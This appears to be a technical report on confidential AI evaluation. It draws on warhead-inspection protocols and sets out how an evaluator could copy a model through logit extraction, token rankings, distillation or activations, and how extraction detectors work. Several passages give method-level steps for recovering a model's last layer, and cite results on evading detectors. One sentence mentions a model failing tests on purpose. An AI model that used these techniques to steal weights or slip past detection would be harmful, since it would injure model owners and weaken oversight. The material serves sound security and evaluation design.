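When inspectors compare warheads with a template, nobody needs to list what a warhead should contain, such as a certain amount of plutonium. The inspectors choose a warhead at random from a missile on active duty as the template, and the host's other warheads of that type have to match it. In the version that Vavrek and colleagues tested, a beam of photons passes through the object and then through a foil that contains the same materials in amounts known only to the host. The inspectors see the combined signal.

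In a warhead verification experiment, plates of depleted uranium represented a warhead and lead represented a hoax. The alarm threshold was a difference of 3 standard deviations between an object and its template. The all-lead hoaxes differed by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, a half-lead hoax by 4.6 and a genuine object by 1.7. The inspectors still receive a whole spectrum and might be able to work out the object's thickness by combining several of the spectrum's peaks. The host can add plates whose thickness the inspectors don't know, which would leave them with only an upper limit on the object's thickness.

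A physical zero-knowledge protocol goes further: if the host is honest, the inspectors learn that the objects match and nothing else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built one from detectors in which neutrons leave countable bubbles:

1. Before the inspection, the host loads several sets of detectors with the inverse of the warhead's neutron image. Where the warhead blocks more neutrons, the detector starts with more bubbles.
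2. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which sets go behind the other objects.
3. The host exposes every object to the same neutron beam, and both sides check its strength.
4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If an object matches, every detector shows the same total, apart from random variation, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

The random choice in the second step prevents the host from pairing a hoax with a detector prepared for it. With ten objects and a measurement that misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's best strategy succeeds 19% of the time, and repeating the test lowers that figure.

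The demonstration used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes and seven detectors, each with about 1,200 bubbles. For the matching object, there was a 47% probability that random variation would produce a deviation at least as large as the one observed. For three of the four hoaxes, that probability was below one in a million billion. For the fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, it was 1.3%, and the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or more tests for differences that small. The method hides the object's features only if the host is honest, because a mismatch leaves some of them visible in the bubble counts. Philippe and colleagues say this may deter cheating.

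*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an information barrier built without digital electronics. The circuit has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to inspect by X-ray, and the sensitive raw signal passes through only 15 of them. It releases neutron counts from two time windows, and the parties agree on the windows, the measuring time and the statistical test beforehand. The circuit distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium by six standard deviations.

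These were all laboratory tests on stand-ins. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm that nuclear weapons were dismantled under an agreement with another party, so the designs for warhead inspection are detailed but have no record of use between rivals.

### Measuring what an inspector learns

Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, proposed a measure of leakage that applies to any inspection method. For a single object it comes to

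learning = log₂(probability of the true design after the measurement / probability before it).

If an inspector gave the true design a probability of 1/8 before the measurement and 1/2 after it, the inspector learned 2 bits. The number of bits is negative if the measurement made the true design seem less likely to the inspector. This is the method's advantage over the usual approach, which counts any gain in certainty as learning, even if the inspector has become certain of something false.

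The average amount the inspector learns has two parts. "Natural learning" depends only on the warheads and the measurement, so the host can calculate it. "Corrective learning" depends on how wrong the inspector's expectations were, which the host can only guess. The natural part is therefore a lower limit on the average amount learned, and Macdonald and Kemp show that no general upper limit exists.

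By the same reasoning, a verdict is limited to one bit on average only if the recipient's expectations were accurate. An evaluator that gives a rival's model a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold learns about 10 bits from a verdict that it did. Rival states often misjudge each other, so they can learn far more than one bit from a verdict.

### Where the comparison with warheads fails

A model owner can retrain its model after every verdict, whereas a warhead stays the same between inspections. A host could also improve its hoax warheads, but it would have to physically build each one, and in the zero-knowledge protocol a failed hoax reveals part of its design. A model owner that fails a test reveals only one bit and can submit another version the next day.

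In these protocols, the inspector and the host both know the equipment, the statistical test and the alarm level, so only the host's secret needs protection. In an AI evaluation, the questions and often the threshold are secret too, and every verdict gives the model's owner some information about them.

Template comparison works when the objects are supposed to be identical, but there is no authenticated safe model that every other model should match. It is therefore suited only to the narrower task of checking that a deployed model is the one that passed the test.

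### Verdicts that nobody can explain or correct

The owner of a model that fails a one-bit test can't tell whether the model got 41 questions right or 180, or whether the grading program misread its answers. The owner therefore doesn't know what to fix and has no evidence to support an appeal.

Some wrong verdicts come from chance. If an evaluation flags any model that gets at least 40 of 200 answers right (20%), a model whose true accuracy is 17% will be flagged about 15% of the time. Both parties could see from a score that the result was close, but a verdict alone is the same whether the model got 40 answers right or 200.

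Malfunctions are worse on a dangerous-capability test, because most of them lower the score. If the enclave's software cuts every answer short, the model gets everything wrong and appears safe. Philippe and colleagues deal with faulty equipment by letting the inspector choose some detectors for retesting after each inspection. An enclave could similarly run a public model whose score the evaluator already knows, and report "invalid" if the result is far from that score. Adding this third outcome raises the limit on what a result can reveal from 1 bit to 1.6 bits, a small increase that is worth accepting to detect a broken test.

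Baker and colleagues also propose backup evaluations on separate chips, perhaps with different test questions. For any ambiguous finding, they suggest that a verifier first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and only later demand more intrusive checks. Each step releases more information, but only about the cases that need it.

### Finding the threshold by repetition

An owner can locate a secret threshold by submitting versions of different ability. Suppose the alarm level is 20%, and the owner has a model that can answer nearly every question and makes versions of it that deliberately fail a chosen share of them. Versions that score 50% and 25% set off the alarm, versions that score 12.5% and 18.75% don't, and one that scores 21.9% does. After five verdicts, the owner has narrowed the threshold to a range of about 3 points. Narrowing it much further would be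 difficult, because the owner can't see the exact scores, and on 200 items each score varies by nearly 3 points through chance. Noise in the verdicts would slow the search.

The evaluator can do the same thing in reverse. If it can change the threshold between runs of one model, eight verdicts are enough to find the exact score among the 201 possible ones. The parties can prevent this by having the evaluator register a hash of the threshold and the questions before the first run. The hash should also cover a long random number, so that nobody can find the threshold by guessing.

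### Runs that stop early

A verdict carries one bit only if every run finishes. If a model can crash a 200-question test at any question, and its owner can see where the run stopped, there are 200 possible stopping points in addition to the two verdicts. These 202 outcomes can carry 7.7 bits, as much as the full score that the parties decided not to release.

Ending a run early to save computing time causes a similar leak. An evaluator might stop as soon as the model reaches the alarm level of 40 right answers. If the run ends after item 50, anyone who knows the rule and sees the stopping point can tell that the model got 80% of those items right.

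In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, whoever launches the enclave has one special privilege, the ability to turn it off and so stop a run. If the model owner hosts the enclave and can see any sign of how the test is going, it could switch the enclave off before a bad verdict comes out. A dishonest evaluator hosting the enclave could switch it off and blame the owner.

Fixed rules remove most of these signals:

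1. If the model crashes on an item, the software marks that item wrong, restarts the model and continues.
2. The enclave releases the verdict at a time agreed in advance, however early the work finishes.
3. If the whole machine stops, the parties may restart once, with the same model, questions and random numbers, so that an honest second run can't produce a different result.
4. A second stop counts against the party hosting the enclave.

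Marking crashed items wrong gives the model's owner no new way to cheat, because the model could have answered those items wrongly anyway. But it hides accidental faults from the engineers who would have to fix them. To find such faults beforehand, each party can develop its code against a mock version of the other's model or test, which Trask and colleagues include as an optional step.

The last rule has a precedent in nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make such a refusal a violation in itself. But a power cut could also stop a run, and a state might not accept a finding against it because of one. A neutral host would avoid the question of blame if both sides trusted it not to stop runs itself.

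### Opening the record in a dispute

The parties can keep the evidence without releasing it. Before shutting down, the enclave encrypts the full transcript and signs a hash of it together with the verdict, so nobody can alter the record later. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the chips sign a certificate for logged data and the verifier tests the data afterwards, in an enclave or on computers that both sides have secured.

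Many disputes wouldn't require anyone to read the transcript. If the owner suspects a grading error, a corrected program can regrade the sealed answers in a new enclave and release a second verdict, which reveals one more bit. A complaint that a question was unfair is harder to settle, since somebody has to read at least that question.

Sealing the record is a risk because it keeps both parties' secrets in one file for as long as a dispute is possible. If opening the file takes both parties' keys, an owner that has benefited from a mistaken pass can refuse. Giving a reviewer a third key prevents this, provided any two of the three keys can open the file. An owner could also dispute every failure just to collect more verdicts, so each regrading should count as another run.

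The reviewer could be a person, an organisation or an AI system. Baker and colleagues expect inspected states to believe more easily in a third party's good faith, but note that third parties take longer to set up and lack a major state's intelligence services. Human auditors remember what they read, so one proposal Baker and colleagues cite would physically isolate volunteer auditors. An AI auditor's memory can be wiped after the review, but both states would have to trust the model itself. In a weapons test between rival states, the reviewer would see one state's dangerous knowledge and the other's model at work, so the two states may not be able to agree on a reviewer.

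Delivering the verdict to only one party is simpler but achieves less. If only the evaluator receives it, the owner learns nothing until the evaluator acts on it. If only the owner receives it, signed by the enclave, the owner can show a regulator a pass and withhold a failure. But a regulator that knows the test took place will infer a failure if the owner shows it nothing, so it learns the verdict anyway.

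## How an evaluator can copy a model from its answers

Answers can also reveal the model's secrets to the evaluator, which chooses the prompts and usually receives far more output than the model owner does. The evaluator could use this output for parameter extraction or distillation. Parameter extraction calculates some of the model's weights from numbers in its output, producing a nearly exact copy of a small part of the model. Distillation produces an approximate copy of some of the model's abilities but does not recover any weights.

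### The scores behind each token

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Most of the model's work goes into condensing the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state. The last layer then multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token:

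logits = W × hidden state.

The number *h* is the model's hidden dimension, or width, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192. Every list of 32,000 logits it produces is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 columns of W, so the lists all lie in a space of at most 8,192 dimensions.

A tiny model shows how an attacker can use this. Suppose it has four tokens and a width of 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Four prompts produce the hidden states (3, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1). The attacker knows none of this and sees only the logits:

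| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The third column is five times the first minus seven times the second, and the fourth is the first minus the second. The first two columns determine the other two, so the model's width is 2.

To detect such relations in a table with thousands of columns, the attacker computes the table's singular values, which measure how far the columns extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The width is the number of non-zero values. In this example the values are 9, 3, 0 and 0, so the width is 2. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop from one value to the next. The method needs slightly more than *h* prompts.

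The same table also reveals the last layer, W, up to a linear transformation. The first two columns form a matrix with the rows (3, 2), (2, 1), (5, 3) and (1, 1), which is W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. The attacker can't find the 2 × 2 matrix from the logits alone, because a model with the four-row matrix as its last layer, and hidden states adjusted to compensate, would produce exactly the same logits.

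### What researchers extracted in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), after checking it on six open models. The method found the width of five of them to within one unit. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The researchers knew of no commercial service that showed users all the logits. OpenAI's service returned the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities) of the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that normally came first. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so after subtracting the bias, the researchers could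 calculate four logits per query, relative to the top token's. At that rate, one complete list of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the whole last layer of two older models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), for $4 and $12. They also found the widths of babbage-002 (1,536) and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Measuring the two GPT-3.5 widths cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those two widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layers of the GPT-3.5 models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, and chose not to do it.

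The last layer is a small part of a model, with about 262 million weights in the largest LLaMA model, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer itself, and no obvious way to copy the layers beneath it, because those involve non-linear steps. The model's width may be the more valuable secret, since it tends to rise with the total number of weights, which companies often don't disclose.

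OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One of the researchers' suggested defences, forbidding users from combining biases with log-probabilities, makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack if users can still set biases, because an attacker can adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token. The best version of this method needed only 3.7 queries per logit.

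Many services have since restricted access to token probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) lists GPT-5 and Claude as returning none and Gemini as returning the top 20.

### Rankings can leak the last layer too

The order of the tokens reveals something about W, even without any numbers. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) studied interfaces that rank the tokens from most to least likely but hide the probabilities, in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*. If two tokens tend to rise and fall together in the rankings across many prompts, their rows in W probably point in similar directions. The researchers applied the singular-value method to full rankings from Pythia 70M, a small open model, and recovered its width and an approximate copy of its last layer.

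Short rankings were much safer. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, and until the rankings included about 16,000 of them, the reconstructed layer was less accurate than the last layer of a sister model trained on slightly different data. Finlayson and colleagues suggest showing no more tokens than the model's width, which is 512 for Pythia 70M.

A ranking of that length could even be useful in an evaluation, because it identifies the last layer that produced it. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the changed model could not have produced any of 100 full rankings from the original. An enclave that holds the tested model could check whether that model could have produced the public service's rankings. This would catch an owner that deployed a different last layer, but not one that changed only the earlier layers.

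Another defence is to disturb the logits slightly. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes deriving the disturbance from a secret hash of the hidden state instead of drawing fresh noise for each query. Repeating a prompt should then give the same disturbance, so an attacker can't average it away.

### Which test outputs allow extraction

An evaluation can quickly reveal enough logits for this attack, because the model computes a new list of them for every token it writes. For a model with a width of 8,192, 17 answers of 500 tokens provide 8,500 lists, which is more than enough. The table assumes that the evaluator has no other access to the model.

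| What the evaluator receives | Can it calculate the last layer? |
|---|---|
| All logits for every token written | Yes, up to a linear transformation |
| The top few log-probabilities, with control of the bias | Yes, with many more queries |
| The top few log-probabilities, without control of the bias | Not by the 2024 method, which needs the same tokens' scores for many prompts |
| Full token rankings | Approximately |
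| Text, with control of the bias | Yes, but more slowly |
| Text, with fixed settings | Not by these methods |
| A score or verdict | No, but a score can reveal the width, and a verdict can narrow it down |

Letting the evaluator ban tokens is as risky as showing it rankings. Finlayson and colleagues point out that someone can eventually recover the full ranking by repeatedly banning the top token and asking again. Settings that the evaluator can't change prevent this. The evaluator could still estimate probabilities by running a prompt many times and counting the results, but measuring a token with a one-in-a-million chance would take millions of runs.

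The last row applies if the evaluator's scoring program can read the logits inside the enclave. A dishonest scoring program could compute the model's width and encode it in the number of right answers it reports. All four widths in the first LLaMA family are multiples of 128. There are 128 such multiples up to 16,384, so identifying one takes 7 bits, and an overall score on 200 items can carry 7.7 bits. Many tests don't need logits, and for those the simplest protection is to give the scoring program only the text.

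### Training on answers and on reasoning

Fixed settings and plain text do not prevent distillation, which needs only prompts and answers. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. During training, the student takes a prompt and the teacher's answer up to some point, then assigns a probability *q* to the token the teacher generated next. The student's loss on that token is −ln *q*, which is about 1.6 when *q* is 0.2 and about 0.2 when *q* is 0.8. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss over all tokens, so the student becomes more likely to generate what the teacher would have generated.

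A student model learns less from a teacher's answers alone than from its reasoning traces, in which the teacher writes out the steps that lead to each answer. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) trained students to sort financial headlines into 35 classes, so one label carries at most 5.1 bits. A trace carries far more, and students trained on both traces and labels needed less data. Traces can also pass on more than the task they come from, since these students recovered some of the general knowledge they had lost when the researchers shrank them. Students trained on labels alone did not recover it.

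If the teacher gives only a short solution, an attacker may be able to get the missing steps by asking more questions. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a method in which the attacker asks the teacher to derive each step of its solution separately. It also cites work on generating detailed traces from only the questions, answers and, optionally, summaries. In an evaluation, the test software would have to ask the follow-up questions by building new prompts from earlier answers. The model owner could notice this when reviewing the code, although there are often good reasons for tests of AI agents to work this way.

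Logits can help distillation as well, because they show the student every probability the teacher considered. But they aren't necessary, as Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, found. They trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to pass this gain on to a student that began as a copy of the untrained model, and measured the share it acquired:

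share of the gain = (student's accuracy − 4.0%) / (44.6% − 4.0%).

Two students saw only the teacher's logits as it read the problems. The one that saw logits for just the top-ranked tokens acquired 12% of the gain, and the one that saw all the logits acquired 56%. A third student, trained on 2,000 written solutions without logits, acquired 96%, and a fourth that had both the solutions and logits matched the teacher. The comparison slightly understates how much a student can learn from logits, because the first two students never saw the teacher work through a solution. In a similar experiment on writing code, students acquired just under half of the gain from logits and all of it from written answers.

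This was an easy case for distillation because the student and teacher had the same size and starting weights. A rival's model would share neither with the model under test.

### How many examples a student needs

Around 2025, several groups found that training a student model on a small number of long reasoning traces could greatly improve its maths. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the sizes of three such training sets, which the table compares with the 200-item test used throughout.

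| Set of answers | Examples | Average tokens per example | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (maths and science, answers from Gemini) | 1,000 | 5,058 | 5.1 million |
| LIMO (maths, answers from QwQ-32B and others) | 817 | 7,126 | 5.8 million |
| S1.1 (maths and science, answers from DeepSeek-R1) | 1,000 | 10,038 | 10 million |
| Ordinary test, short answers | 200 | 500 | 0.1 million |
| The same test with full reasoning traces | 200 | 5,000 | 1 million |

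A test with short answers supplies only about a fiftieth as much text as the smallest of these sets. But if the transcripts include full reasoning, five different tests supply as much as S1. Whether the transcripts include reasoning therefore matters more than a moderate change in the number of items.

Even 1,000 examples may be more than a narrow task needs. *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026) varied the number of teacher traces and found that the student's own performance levelled off at around 100. Larger sets kept improving the complete system, in which the student worked with a second model that analysed links between accounts. The paper directly measures how ability grows with data, but planning a laboratory procedure requires much more than recognising the few patterns needed to detect fraud. The results for maths, code and fraud come from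 different students and tasks, so they don't combine into a general curve.

The small sets probably work because the student already has most of the knowledge. *LIMO* (2025), which introduced the set of 817 examples, argues that a few good examples serve as templates for using what a model learned in its original training. Researchers had often assumed that complex reasoning required more than 100,000 examples. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) adds that S1 and LIMO mainly improved performance in the subjects their sets covered.

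A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion weights often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. Strong teachers did especially poorly with much weaker students. An evaluator could therefore gain a lot from a leading model's transcripts if its own model is nearly as good, but might gain little if it has only a small model.

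### The allegations of 2026

Companies that want to copy a wide range of abilities appear to collect far more data than any test produces. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, all three sought Claude's most distinctive abilities, such as coding, using tools and reasoning. It also alleged that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce training data.

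Sixteen million exchanges equal 80,000 tests of 200 items each. Anthropic's later *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Also in September, a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six companies of distillation, including the three accused in February, and described it as central to how they develop models. At the end of that month, Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot too.

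*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described commentators who were sceptical of the February allegations and pointed to Anthropic's own disputes over training data, including its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The article included no reply from the three companies. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days between the two releases. Outside researchers also said that the officials had offered no evidence. The 15-day gap makes it unlikely that Fable's public release shaped all of K3's training, but it doesn't rule out a short final stage using a small set of examples.

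China's commerce ministry responded to the US announcements in September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common practice, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

Anthropic can count the requests to its own service, so its totals are probably the most reliable part of its report. It had to infer who was behind the accounts from network addresses, payment details and similar traces. It also competes with the accused companies and supports export controls against China. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. Anthropic says distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the companies collected, so the totals are a poor guide to the minimum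 an evaluator would need.

### What dangerous transcripts could teach

An evaluator can collect a few thousand transcripts. Testers often run each item several times because a model's answers vary, and ten runs of a 200-item test produce 2,000 answers. Nie and colleagues used the same number, although ten answers to one question are probably less useful for training a copy than answers to ten different questions.

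If the explanation in *LIMO* is right, the effect would depend on what the student model has already learned. A model trained on the published virology literature may have most of the relevant facts but be unable to combine them into a workable plan, and 1,000 good traces might teach it to do so. A student without those facts would learn only the ones in the transcripts. The answers from one short-answer test come to about 75,000 words, which is enough for several detailed procedures but not for a whole field of knowledge.

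These transcripts could also contain answers that no customer can get, because evaluators may need to test a model with its safeguards off to measure its ability rather than its refusals. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, turned public data on software flaws into hacking exercises and collected solutions from US models for training. Zhipu reportedly gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and switched to models it considered less well protected. Similar exercises are standard in cyber tests, so an evaluator who ran them on a model with its safeguards off would receive the kind of transcripts Zhipu was allegedly seeking.

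The evaluator could also use its scoring rules to discard wrong answers before training. However, the people who wrote the questions normally know the answers, so a state with good experts may learn few new facts. It would gain most from tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, such as finding a way into a computer system, because a successful transcript records a method that the testers may not have known.

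None of the published measurements of small training sets concerns weapons or cyberattacks. The closest evidence is Anthropic's statement that, in its own research, distilling a leading model could help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning carrying over from one field to another. If so, removing the most dangerous answers from a transcript would not make the rest harmless. But it is unclear whether a few thousand exchanges would have this effect, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting distillation.

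For a narrow skill, a model owner can't assume that a test is too small for the evaluator to copy the skill from. Grading the answers inside the enclave avoids the problem, because 200 marks of right or wrong give the evaluator nothing to imitate. When the evaluator has to read the answers itself, as AVERI apparently did in the 2026 pilot, the owner can ask that the transcripts leave out the model's reasoning. The evaluator would then lose evidence of how the model reached its answers, including possible signs that it was failing on purpose.

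### What access to internal activations would add

Activations are the numbers that pass from one layer of a model to the next while it works, and the last set of them is called the hidden state. Some evaluators want to see these numbers because they may reveal knowledge that the model's answers hide. But access to them also removes the main obstacles to copying the model's weights.

In the example with four tokens, the attacker found the last layer, W, multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. The columns of that matrix are the hidden states for the first two prompts, (3, 2) and (2, 1). An attacker that can see these hidden states can undo the multiplication and recover W exactly.

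The same algebra can recover weights deeper in the model. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices that multiply a list of inputs to produce a list of outputs. If an evaluator can see both lists, each token gives it one equation for every row of the matrix. A matrix with 8,192 inputs therefore needs 8,192 independent tokens, again about 17 answers of 500 tokens, and a matrix four times as wide needs about 66 answers. The non-linear steps that limited Carlini and colleagues to the last layer would no longer matter, because the evaluator could solve for each matrix separately.

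In principle, one 200-item test with complete activations could reveal nearly all of a model's weights. Rounding would introduce errors, and some weights would stay hidden because the test never used them, for instance in models that activate only some of their parts for each token. The amount of data also suggests that a leak this large is possible. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, storing one activation list per layer per token at 16 bits a number takes about a trillion bits for a test with short answers, which is comparable to the 1.6 trillion bits in a model with 100 billion weights.

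Activations from a few layers would still help with distillation, though they would not allow this calculation. Ghita and colleagues mention earlier methods that train a student to match its teacher's hidden states as well as its outputs. Gradients, which measure how the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly, are also sensitive. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which gradients were enough to copy a simple two-layer network almost bit for bit.

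An enclave lets the evaluator use activations without receiving them. The evaluator can send in a probe, a small program that reads the activations and estimates, for example, whether they encode the answer to a question when the model outputs "I don't know". If the enclave releases only the number of items the probe flags out of 200, the evaluator receives at most 7.7 bits, the same as for an ordinary score. The evaluator often has to train the probe on the model's own activations, and should do this inside the enclave too. A linear probe for a model of width 8,192 contains about 131,000 bits at 16 bits per number, so the enclave should delete it after the test.

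## Detecting copying attempts without showing the questions to the model owner

Companies that sell access to their models look for distillation by monitoring traffic. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 stood out partly because their prompts were repetitive, concentrated on a few abilities and sent in huge numbers. The company also looks for prompts that ask a model to write out its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that newer methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Detection accounts for only part of this reduction. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), the company also restricted access to the reasoning and tightened usage limits on accounts that kept trying to extract it.

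In a confidential evaluation, the model owner can't read the prompts. An evaluator could mix 1,000 requests for training data with its test questions, and the owner would have no way to notice.

### A detector inside the enclave

A program can read the prompts on the owner's behalf:

1. The owner proposes a detector, with its alarm threshold and any data it uses for comparison. Both parties check it along with the rest of the software.
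2. The evaluator sends its encrypted prompts into the enclave, where the detector reads them.
3. The enclave holds back the model's answers until the detector has finished.
4. The detector releases one bit, alarm or no alarm, to a recipient the parties have agreed on. The enclave deletes the detector's other results.

The third step is an advantage over a public service, which has to send out answers while its detector is still collecting evidence. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of their first attack, but the attackers may already have useful answers by then.

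An evaluator that has read the detector's code can practise evading it. In published tests, attackers that knew how a detector worked could sometimes evade it, but this usually had drawbacks. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) let an attacker choose prompts that their detector would classify as ordinary. When these prompts made up 5% of the traffic, the detection rate fell from 84% to 70%. The accuracy of the attacker's copy at judging film reviews also fell, from 76% to 67%.

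### Three ways to recognise copying

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) uses the distances between one client's queries to detect attempts to copy an image classifier. Attackers often copied these classifiers by submitting a few real images and then many slightly altered versions. For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class. An honest client's distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker that alters every image by the same amount produces many nearly identical distances, which appear as spikes in the distribution. After 100 queries, PRADA starts to calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve, and raises an alarm if it drops below a threshold.

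*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduces VarDetect, which instead compares queries with the model's training data. A neural network learns to map training images to one region of an abstract space and noisy versions of them to another. VarDetect then checks whether a user's last 100 queries fall in the same region as the training images.

Liu and colleagues' detector compares a whole window of 1,500 prompts with ordinary users' prompts. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that VarDetect also uses. In its squared form this is

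average similarity within the window + average similarity within the ordinary prompts − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If all three averages are 0.2, the result is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, and the window looks ordinary. The detector sets its threshold by comparing batches of ordinary prompts with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

| Detector | What it reads | Test data | Attacks detected | False alarms |
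|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | One client's queries so far, and the class the model gives each | Images of digits and traffic signs | All three on digits, and three or four out of four on traffic signs | 0–0.6% of 50-query blocks |
| VarDetect | A user's last 100 queries, and training data | Images of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs | All three main types, at a suitable threshold | None at that threshold, but no measured rate |
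| Traffic windows | 1,500 prompts, and a sample of ordinary prompts | 14 pairs of attack and ordinary text | 100% of windows with only attack prompts, 59% with 5% attack prompts | 0.3% of windows |

PRADA detected two of the three attacks on the digit classifier after 120 to 130 queries and the third after 5,560. It does worse when attackers use unaltered images from other sources. *D-ADD* (2025) found that this makes it unsuitable for detecting general copying attacks such as KnockoffNets. It also did no better than chance on text. When Liu and colleagues applied the original method to prompts, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

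Detection may also come too late to prevent copying. Pal and colleagues blocked attackers as soon as VarDetect detected them. This reduced the accuracy of a clothing classifier copied using unrelated photographs from 81% to 12%. A classifier copied using altered versions of real clothing images still reached 76%, compared with 85% without the defence.

Attackers who know how PRADA and VarDetect work can sometimes evade them. Juuti and colleagues estimated that evading PRADA would take about three to ten extra harmless-looking queries for every attack query. Pal and colleagues found that attackers couldn't disguise their images even with full access to VarDetect's network. On the clothing images, however, VarDetect with a low threshold missed attackers when only 5% of their queries were attacks.

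### Detectors that keep no history

PRADA has to store many of a client's earlier queries, and VarDetect keeps the last 100. This is harmless within one session, because the enclave can delete the queries at the end. But to compare sessions, the enclave would have to save the queries, and the saved file would contain the evaluator's secret test.

The traffic-window detector suits an enclave better because it needs only the current prompts and a fixed sample of ordinary ones, so the enclave doesn't have to keep any data from the session afterward. A test usually arrives as one batch, and ten runs of a 200-item test are more than enough to fill one window. If the evaluator runs each item only once, the detector should still catch nearly every set in which at least a quarter of the prompts are attacks, but it will probably miss many in which the share is 5% or 10%. When 5% of the prompts were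 attacks, Liu and colleagues' detection rate was 74.4% with windows of 1,500 prompts and 1.2% with windows of 100.

### Honest tests that look like attacks

These detectors look for unusual traffic, which includes dangerous-capability tests. The questions in such a test cover a few subjects, often follow a template and may be repeated many times. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 within the test, 0.2 within ordinary prompts and 0.1 between the two. The formula above then gives 0.6 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, even though nobody is trying to copy the model.

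Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would be a serious problem. One of their attacks systematically explored a model's medical knowledge. When compared with ordinary users' medical questions, it was among the easier attacks to detect. A test of knowledge about viruses would probably differ from ordinary questions in much the same way.

Juuti and colleagues also found that an honest client can trigger many false alarms at PRADA's strictest setting, in their case a simulated car that photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches. At a low threshold, VarDetect also flagged harmless users who submitted kinds of traffic sign missing from the training data.

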